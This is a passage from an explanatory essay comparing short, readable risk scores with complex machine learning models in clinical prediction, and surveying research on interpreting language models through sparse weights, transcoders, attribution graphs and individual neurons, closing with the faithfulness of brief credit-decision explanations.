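A newer comparison lets us separate the two. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Modeling Using Deep Learning, Machine Learning, and Statistical Methods*, predicted death within 90 days of admission to a large Singapore hospital. They used 124,873 admissions and 60 candidate variables, and the patient died within the 90 days in about a tenth of admissions. They repeated the comparison with 25 variables on Asian intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, an American database. The table gives the C-index, a version of the AUC for survival times. It is the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients died sooner.

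| Model | Variables, Singapore | C-index | Variables, US | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScore-Survival (points) | 16 | 0.867 | 7 | 0.788 |
| Random forest | 16 | 0.876 | 7 | 0.736 |
| Boosted trees | 16 | 0.880 | 7 | 0.783 |
| Cox model | 60 | 0.879 | 25 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 60 | 0.889 | 25 | 0.772 |
| Boosted trees | 60 | 0.891 | 25 | 0.786 |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | 60 | 0.893 | 25 | 0.794 |

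In Singapore, the points score trails the neural network by 0.026. Less than half of that gap comes from the shorter list, since boosted trees lose only 0.011 when cut from 60 variables to 16. With 16 variables each, boosted trees beat the points score by 0.013, which is roughly what the score loses by using bands and whole numbers. Boosted trees with 16 variables also match the Cox model with all 60, so a flexible formula makes up for a shorter list here.

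A short list of facts predicts well partly because a few facts matter a great deal. In the Cox model with all 60 variables, cancer that had spread multiplied the rate of death by 6.7, and cancer ranked first in every method. In this respect, the risk of death after admission is more like LDL cholesterol than height.

The Singapore score is still longer than most people could take in, and some of its items look unnecessary. It includes both blood pressure readings, and both sodium and chloride, which tend to rise and fall together. It also includes the count of basophils, a type of white blood cell, which had no significant association with death in the Cox analyses, either alone or alongside the other variables. The count may have a curved effect that a Cox model misses, or AutoScore may have included it needlessly. The American score has only seven items and performs within 0.006 of the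 neural network. But the sample was small enough that the plausible range for the score's performance is 0.70 to 0.88, so the study could have missed a much larger gap.

Other studies also find that the form of the model can matter more than the number of inputs. Shakhmatova, Kriukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-AF 13*, predicted which of 17,562 heart patients in Moscow would develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They extracted 73 features from discharge reports and trained a combination of several machine learning methods, mostly based on trees. Cutting the 73 features to 13 barely changed the model's performance. Its AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.725 for the next 24 months and stayed at 0.696 over the whole follow-up period.

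A doctor could memorize those 13 features but couldn't follow how the model combines them. To get a score that works on paper, the team fitted a linear model, cut the list to nine items and rounded the weights. The linear model's AUC was 0.643 at 24 months. The drop of 0.08 can't all be due to brevity, because the switch changed the formula as well as the number of items. Four established scores did no better on the same patients, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.64.

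*Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* compares three methods given the same ten predictors. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.728, a random forest 0.787, and TabPFN, a large pretrained model, 0.822. None of the gap can come from the number of variables, but the sample was small and the scores varied a lot between test groups.

Sometimes a simple score does well because one of its inputs already sums up many others. Riepe, van de Water and colleagues (2025), in *90-day mortality prediction in elective visceral surgery using machine learning*, trained models on abdominal operations at one surgical centre and tested them on 1,898 operations at another. The Charlson index, which adds up points for a patient's existing diseases, had an AUC of 0.81 on its own, compared with 0.72 for an anaesthetist's grade of the patient's general health. Logistic regression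 reached 0.84 and boosted trees 0.86, but both used 78 features, so even the logistic regression was not a short model. The Charlson index alone came within 0.05 of the best model, much as a single outside risk estimate did in the credit data.

### A pretrained model for tables

TabPFN is a model trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it predicts the missing ones in a single pass without further training. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared it with twelve ordinary methods on twelve clinical tasks, such as predicting five-year survival in colorectal cancer. TabPFN beat the best ordinary method on two tasks and lost on ten, though most of the gaps in AUC were 0.02 or less.

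This result has little bearing on short models. The tables had between 15 and 1,877 variables, and the best ordinary method was always a combination of many trees, never logistic regression. The comparison also favours the ordinary methods a little, because TabPFN was compared with whichever of the twelve did best on the test patients. Fewer variables might have been enough for predicting a heart disease called amyloidosis, since the team estimated that a small group of variables contributed most to TabPFN's predictions. Nobody retrained a model on that group alone, so the accuracy of a short version is unknown.

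Results on other datasets are mixed. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* puts TabPFN and the boosted-tree program CatBoost in the top tier on eight hospital datasets, while most other neural networks for tables were unstable and sometimes did worse than simple baselines. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that TabPFN and similar models do well on small and medium clinical datasets but fall behind boosted trees on large intensive care databases, where several neural networks ranked below logistic regression. A larger model therefore doesn't reliably predict better on clinical tables, even with plenty of data.

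### Whole patient records

Larger models have a clearer advantage when they can use a patient's whole history. A table might record that someone has diabetes, but the full record also shows when they were diagnosed, what drugs they were given afterwards and how often they went back to hospital. Researchers pretrain models on millions of patient histories, for example by training them to predict the next event, and then adapt them to a particular question.

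EHRSHOT is a public benchmark based on the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. On tasks that involve predicting patient outcomes, such as a long hospital stay or readmission within 30 days, a model pretrained on patient records had an average AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for logistic regression. Logistic regression did better at predicting new diagnoses, such as pancreatic cancer within a year, with an average AUC of 0.749 compared with 0.707 for the pretrained model.

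Newer pretrained models have closed that gap. Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, report that the best three models averaged 0.833 to 0.836 on patient outcomes and 0.756 to 0.759 on new diagnoses. Despite these averages, newer models did worse on some rare diseases. CEHR-XGPT, the team's own model, scored 0.668 for coeliac disease, compared with 0.758 for the best older model, and 0.834 for pancreatic cancer, compared with 0.885. Only 1.3% of cases in the coeliac task were positive, so the coeliac scores are imprecise.

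Pang and colleagues also tested models on six questions about patients in New York. Their logistic regression used the number of times each medical code appeared in a patient's record.

| Task | Logistic regression on code counts | CEHR-XGPT | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission after heart failure | 0.641 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| Heart failure after type 2 diabetes | 0.779 | 0.835 | 0.850 |
| Hospital admission within two years | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.850 |
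| Death within a year of going home | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| Stroke after atrial fibrillation | 0.705 | 0.783 | 0.763 |
| Bypass surgery after coronary disease | 0.848 | 0.917 | 0.908 |

MOTOR, another pretrained model, was trained to forecast when thousands of different events would happen. Both pretrained models beat logistic regression on every task. But the regression isn't a short model either, because it has a weight for every code it counts, and there can be thousands of codes. It also used default software settings, and careful tuning might have narrowed the gaps. The regression mainly lacks the order and timing of events, so these comparisons show the value of using that information. A ten-item score might do better or worse than the long regression. The emergency department study by Renc and colleagues included a short score built from local data, AutoScore, and ETHOS beat it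 by 0.08.

Larger models have more room to improve predictions of cancer, because early signs may be scattered over years of visits. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict eight common cancers three years before diagnosis. For pancreatic cancer, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.732 and MOTOR had 0.845. The figures were 0.806 and 0.878 for colorectal cancer, and 0.942 and 0.948 for prostate cancer. The boosted trees were far from a short model, with about 27,000 features from diagnoses alone. MOTOR also had laboratory results, which the trees lacked. CEHR-GPT, a pretrained model with the same kinds of data as the trees, scored 0.796 for pancreatic cancer and 0.827 for colorectal cancer, so the extra data may explain a good part of MOTOR's lead.

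The same study tests rules with only one or two items, the kind doctors use to decide whom to screen. For each rule, Park and colleagues used a boosted-tree model based only on past diagnoses to flag the same share of people as the rule did. They compared the "lift" of the two methods, which is how much more common the cancer was among flagged people than in the whole population.

| Cancer | Rule | Share of people flagged | Lift, rule | Lift, model |
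|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | Aged 45 or older | 64% | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Lung | Smoking history and aged 50 to 80 | 23% | 2.59 | 2.89 |
| Prostate | Aged 55 to 69 | 30% | 1.84 | 2.95 |
| Liver | Hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 15.9 | 22.2 |
| Pancreatic | Inherited risk mutation | 1% | 4.71 | 15.3 |
| Breast | BRCA mutation | 0.4% | 5.90 | 21.6 |

Multiplying the lift by the share of people flagged gives the share of cancers found. Flagging everyone over 45, or 64% of people, finds about 89% of colorectal cancers. No method could do much better, because the highest possible lift when flagging that many people is 1.56. The model also didn't have the patient's age as an input. When a hospital can examine only one person in a hundred, how a method ranks the people at highest risk matters much more. For pancreatic cancer, the mutation rule finds about 5% of cases at that limit, and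 the model finds about 15%.

### Heart traces

Raw signals are harder still for a short score. A standard electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles for ten seconds. At 500 readings a second from each angle, that makes 60,000 numbers. A doctor could learn nothing from any ten of them, so a short score can use the recording only after someone has turned it into a few measurements.

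Shakhmatova and colleagues did this for atrial fibrillation. Their 13 features include a delay in the signal between the upper and lower chambers of the heart and the number of extra beats from the upper chambers in 24 hours. The median count was 130 in patients who later developed atrial fibrillation and 34 in those who didn't. A day's recording contains roughly 100,000 heartbeats, and this one count keeps some of the information useful for the prediction.

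A short risk score can't use patterns that nobody has thought to measure. EchoNext, which Poterucha and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a neural network that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to find such disease. EchoNext did better than cardiologists who had only the electrocardiograms, so these must contain useful information that the cardiologists weren't using. A score made only of standard measurements would probably miss some of it. Hu and colleagues, who see little need for complex models for tabular data, agree that machine learning does better with images, text and signals.

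A designer could feed the network's learned features into an additive model, so that a doctor could see how each feature changed the risk. But the doctor could check only the final sum, as with the concepts in the image models.

### When a small gap in AUC changes decisions

An AUC averages over all possible cut-offs, but a hospital has to choose one. We can compare the two Singapore models at the extremes, the points score (0.867) and the neural network (0.893), if we treat those figures as ordinary AUCs and assume that each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for patients who die and patients who survive. Of 1,000 admissions, about 102 end in death within 90 days. If the hospital sets each model's cut-off so that a tenth of the survivors trigger an alarm, both models would raise about 90 false alarms. The points score would catch 63 of the deaths and the neural network would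 catch 70.

Decision curve analysis, which Mahesh and colleagues used for the heart-pump score, weighs those alarms against each other:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at 20% accepts four false alarms for each true alarm, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true one. In the example, the points score has a net benefit of about 40 per 1,000 patients and the network about 47. Acting on every patient would give a negative net benefit, so most of the gain comes from using either model.

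The Singapore hospital admits more than 36,000 emergency patients a year, so the remaining seven per 1,000 would mean about 250 more correct warnings. That is a lot if a warning leads to treatment that saves lives, but the better ranking changes nothing if staff already watch those patients closely or no treatment would help.

A modest gap in AUC can also hide a large difference when the outcome is rare. In the surgery study by Riepe and colleagues, only 4% of patients died. The Charlson index had an AUC 0.05 lower than boosted trees. On another measure, roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over different cut-offs, the Charlson index scored 0.11 and boosted trees scored 0.20. The second gap is more informative for a team with few intensive care beds. Logistic regression on all 78 features scored 0.19, so nearly all the improvement was possible without boosted trees, though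 not with a short list of features.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it also misses predicted risks that are too high or too low. A patient whose true risk is 15% may appear to be at 30% and get treatment meant for sicker people. Hu and colleagues note that 56 of the 71 studies in the 2019 review didn't report whether predicted risks matched actual ones. In the American data that Wang and colleagues used, the seven-item score ranked patients slightly less well than the neural network, but its predicted survival chances were closer to what happened, with an average squared error of 0.126 compared with 0.147. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the smaller error may be due to chance.

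### What a readable model revealed about asthma

A model can even score better on past patients by learning a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Then a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

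Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But a hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that kept the risk low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they had no way to find out what else it had learned.

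In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had trained that network, returned to the problem with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They fitted an additive model with extra terms for some pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so it could be read term by term without losing accuracy. The asthma effect was a separate term that a doctor could spot and remove.

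The model used 46 features, too many for a person to take in at once, but it exposed the problem because asthma had its own visible term. A shorter model could have hidden the problem. If a ten-item score left asthma out, other items common among people with asthma, such as certain drugs, might have carried some of the same misleading effect. Removing the asthma term would make the model safer but could lower its AUC on past patients, because those with asthma did die less often.

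The atrial fibrillation score raises a similar question. The version for the whole follow-up period subtracts five points if a patient takes clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, and two points for a past procedure to open a blocked artery. Anyone who reads the score can ask whether the drug and the procedure protect the heart's rhythm or merely identify patients who already get closer care. Shakhmatova and colleagues suggest the second kind of explanation for another surprise in their data, that patients who had already had a heart attack were at lower risk. If it also holds for clopidogrel, prescribing the drug would lower a patient's score without changing the real risk.

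## What it costs to make a language model's internals sparse

A doctor can question the clopidogrel item because it is one of nine lines on a page. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody wrote down what any of them is for. Some researchers have responded by training models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Others leave the model unchanged and either translate its internal activity into a shorter list of features or argue that its existing parts are easier to understand than they look.

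### Why the activity inside a language model is dense

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. For each token in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each of the model's layers adds to this list. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), describes the two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information within each position.

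An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation *a*, and uses it to update the list *x*:

$$a = f(w \cdot x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + a\,v$$

Here *w* and *v* are the neuron's input and output weights, and *f* is a fixed curve. If the residual stream has 2,048 entries, or channels, an ordinary neuron reads from and writes to all of them, so it has 4,096 connections. Thousands of other neurons use the same channels.

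Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *T* is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Nothing in this formula rewards a weight for being zero. As with ridge regression, the slightest gain in fit is enough to keep a weight in use.

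Many researchers also blame *superposition*. On this hypothesis, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Training with 999 of every 1,000 weights at zero

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest values in each table of weights to zero. The models started dense, and the team gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights were nonzero, so a neuron with 4,096 possible connections kept about four.

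The team then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a second program removed as many nodes as it could before the loss on the task reached 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a neuron or one of the channels that a layer reads or writes, and the program removed it by freezing it at its average value. The remaining nodes and the connections between them form a *circuit*. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well.

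The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, so a few sentences can fully explain how the model does the task. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

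A second circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, because a long list dilutes the average. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is strong evidence that the explanation is right. But this circuit is less self-contained than the first. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the team simplified away have another 1,217. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked these tasks because they looked simple.

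If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at predicting ordinary code. The paper plots this tradeoff but doesn't summarize it in a single number. When the team made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted better and its circuits got smaller. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections. The sparse stock-pricing model similarly improved when it had more candidate factors to choose from.

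A sparse model can match a dense one by being much larger, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run. Better methods might remove some of this overhead, such as the waste from neurons that stop working during training. The rest comes from hardware, because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models would still be slower, because the wiring needed to send each weight to its own destination takes up space. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the best dense ones.

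They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, but the study used existing small models, including one of OpenAI's, so it didn't test whether larger ones would be readable too.

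To try to get around the inefficiency of sparse models, Gao and colleagues trained one alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that convert each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the quotation mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other kind of mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. If the method worked at scale, the dense model could keep making the predictions and the sparse one would only have to explain them.

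### Rewriting the activity as a list of features

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that supplied the image concepts for De Santis and colleagues, also leave the original model unchanged. A *transcoder* is a close relative that learns to imitate what an MLP layer does. Both work in two steps:

$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

The first step turns the model's activity *x* into a long list of feature activations *a*, and the second tries to rebuild a target *y* from them. For an autoencoder the target is *x* itself. For a transcoder it is the output of the MLP layer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, trains transcoders to minimize an objective that, for a single layer, amounts to

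$$\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert w_i\rVert\, a_i\right)$$

where $w_i$ contains feature *i*'s output weights, and *λ* and *c* are constants. The first term measures the error and the second penalizes active features. The tanh curve climbs from 0 to 0.76 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but can gain only another 0.24 however large the input gets. The penalty therefore discourages weak activity and mostly spares strong activity, which avoids some of the lasso's excessive shrinkage. The zeros are in the activations here, not the weights. A dictionary may contain millions of features, of which a few hundred are active on any token.

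Researchers can measure how much information the features miss by running the language model on the reconstruction instead of its real activity and seeing how much worse it predicts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls this the downstream loss. OpenAI reported that year that GPT-4, running on an autoencoder's reconstruction, performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

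A small loss wouldn't by itself make the features useful. The same paper points out that a large enough dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible state of the model. That dictionary would reconstruct every state perfectly with one active feature but explain nothing, like the bank's "risk index".

Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders on an experimental 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

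| Model | Features in the largest dictionary | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The error is larger for the more capable model, even with three times as many features. The team then ran the 18-layer model with the features replacing every MLP layer. This replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the replacement would match it more often on everyday text. Even so, using the readable replacement instead of the original would mean losing a lot of accuracy.

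### Pruning a graph until a person can read it

The original model can still make the predictions, and the replacement is needed only to explain them. To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back to the replacement as separate, unexplained nodes and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt. They then draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another.

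One prompt names a fictional organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by a bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for outputting their first letters, and these activate a feature for outputting "DAG".

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. To shorten it, the researchers take the absolute sizes of each node's incoming arrows and scale them to add up to 1. With these shares in a table *A*, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

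$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose a feature supplies 20% of the output's input directly. It also supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 60% of the output's input. The first feature's total influence is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The program keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. The table shows the result for another acronym.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
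|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the graph explains, with errors and deleted nodes counted as unexplained. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean the 55 nodes alone would produce the right token 70% of the time. The smallest graph in the table has nearly three times as many nodes as a readable explanation has factors, and it leaves 42% of that input unexplained. The diagrams in the paper are simpler because the researchers grouped similar features by hand and left out parts they considered boring. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour those diagrams explain.

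The graphs describe the replacement model, so the researchers also checked them against the real one by switching off one feature at a time and measuring the effect on others. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but less so over further layers. The first graphs also couldn't show why an attention layer attended to one word rather than another, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later worked on.

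In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Reconstruction error arises because a second network has to translate the first one's activity. If people could understand a model's own neurons, they could skip the translation. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that people can mostly understand them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he takes back evidence for superposition that he had helped discover. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was detecting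 a V shape that both share.

Cammarata retrained that image model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. If those figures are right, making the neurons easier to interpret didn't make the model's predictions worse, since the same changes were meant to improve learning.

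Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", a combination that looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps in between. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for him to ignore it and on what counts as one job.

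Research at Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap (2026) supports part of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and a book of the Bible, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (John the Ripper and the Gospel of John). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to it.

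Researchers disagree about whether neurons work as well as learned features. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoders were substantially better than neurons with their weak activations removed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. These results could both be correct, because the two studies compared neurons with different kinds of learned features.

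*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, that would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%, for example from 50% to 47%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

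A reply on the forum LessWrong checked whether this holds for other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons that 23 open models needed for each token. These are the results for the four families of dense models:

| Family | Size, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
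| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows so much that the largest model still needs twenty times as many as the smallest. Listing 286,000 neurons at fifty per page would take about 5,700 pages for a single token. Goodfire's count also left out one group of neurons that is active on every token. Including that group, its model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%.

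If the claims about neurons hold up, part of the loss that researchers measured with autoencoders and transcoders came from their choice of features, as it did with the early concept models for images. Neurons reproduce a model's activity exactly as long as none are removed. But the neuron tests with low loss keep tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, while Haiku's transcoder uses 235 features per token, with an error of 21.7%. The tests don't show how well a model would predict with only 235 neurons. A single narrow task may need far fewer neurons than these tests keep, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

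Easily understood neurons can also be less accurate in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for detecting harmful text by looking at what activates them and what they contribute. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

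Other researchers are sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still understand this little, because a decision depends on how hundreds of thousands of neurons interact.

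### Compute cost and capability ceiling

Gao and colleagues report that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one. A developer can meet that need by spending more, which wouldn't be possible with a true limit on capability. If that factor applied at every size, a sparse model equal to a dense one that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion, which a large company could afford. Matching a dense model that cost $1 billion would take at least $100 billion, and every answer the sparse model gave would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. For a developer already spending as much as it can, the extra expense would limit capability in practice, though that limit would rise as computing got cheaper.

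In OpenAI's experiments, wider sparse models kept getting better at predicting and easier to understand, so the results have not shown a hard limit on how capable a readable model can be. They can't rule one out, because the largest models were small and the tasks were about as hard as closing a quotation mark. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a rule that allowed only readable models would exclude the most capable ones, however much money was spent on making them readable.

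Autoencoders, attribution graphs and the study of neurons explain a model after it has been trained, so they leave its accuracy unchanged. They do take computing power and researchers' time, and their explanations lose some fidelity to the model. More money helps here too, because it pays for larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues found that these made their graphs more complete, with diminishing returns.

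Two leading laboratories have turned away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey mainly cites urgent needs, such as investigating models that have misbehaved and monitoring reasoning that the models don't write down. The change is therefore weak evidence that full explanations are impossible, but it may leave fewer people working to make them more efficient.

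## Whether a short explanation can be true to a complex decision

People affected by a model's decision usually want to know the reason for it, not how the whole model works. When a bank turns down an applicant, a few sentences may be enough to tell her why. An explanation written after the decision can't make the model less accurate, but keeping it short can make it a wrong or incomplete account of what the model computed. Attribution graphs small enough to read had the same problem, because they left much of the language model's activity unexplained.

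### Two refusals with the same score

Suppose a lender's model adds up contributions from 100 facts about each applicant and refuses a loan if the total is above zero. For Ana, 60 facts contribute +0.1 each and 40 contribute −0.1 each, so her score is 6.0 − 4.0 = +2.0. The lender gives her four reasons, the most that American lenders usually give. Any four of the facts against her add only 0.4 to her score, so without them it would be 1.6 and the lender would still refuse.

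Another applicant, Ben, also scores +2.0. Two facts about him contribute +1.5 and +1.0. Of the other 98 facts, 24 contribute +0.01 each and 74 contribute −0.01 each.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Facts named in the explanation | 4 | 2 |
| Their total contribution | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| Score without them | +1.6 (refused) | −0.5 (approved) |
| Fewest facts whose removal reverses the refusal | 20 | 2 |
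| Fewest facts that guarantee a refusal even if all the others change sign | 51 | 2 |

Ben's explanation is short and practically complete. Ana's four reasons are all true, but they will mislead her if she spends a year fixing those four problems and expects to get the loan. Two honest analysts could also give her lists with nothing in common, because there are 487,635 ways to choose four facts from 60 equally important ones.

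Ana's score can be explained briefly and exactly by saying that 60 facts counted against her and 40 in her favour. But she can't learn from this which facts they were or what to change. Whether a short explanation can be faithful depends on what it is allowed to mention, as it did with the average of a thousand indicators.

### Two measures of error

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study explanations that give a weight to at most *k* yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1. The weights must add up to the model's actual output for the case in question, *x*. To see how well an explanation works, the researchers make altered copies of the case, *z*, by flipping features at random. They then compare the explanation's output, *w*·*z*, with the model's, *f*(*z*), in two ways:

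$$\text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac14\,(w\cdot z - f(z))^2\right]$$

$$\text{relevance error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac14\,(f(z) - f(x))^2 \;\middle|\; w\cdot z = w\cdot x\right]$$

Fidelity error averages the mismatch over all the copies. Relevance error covers only the copies that look the same as the original according to the explanation. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of those copies that get the opposite decision. In the researchers' example, a bank approves a loan and cites the borrower's high income and low debt. If the model would refuse 2% of the applicants who match on both points, the relevance error is 0.02. An explanation that guaranteed approval could need six conditions instead of two.

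If each of Ana's facts flips with a probability of 27%, about 12% of the copies that share her four named facts get approved. By the same measure, then, her explanation has an error of about 12%, compared with about 18% for an explanation that named no facts. A low error means little without that comparison, because most copies resemble the original closely enough to get the same decision anyway. Ben's explanation has an error of zero because his two facts determine the decision.

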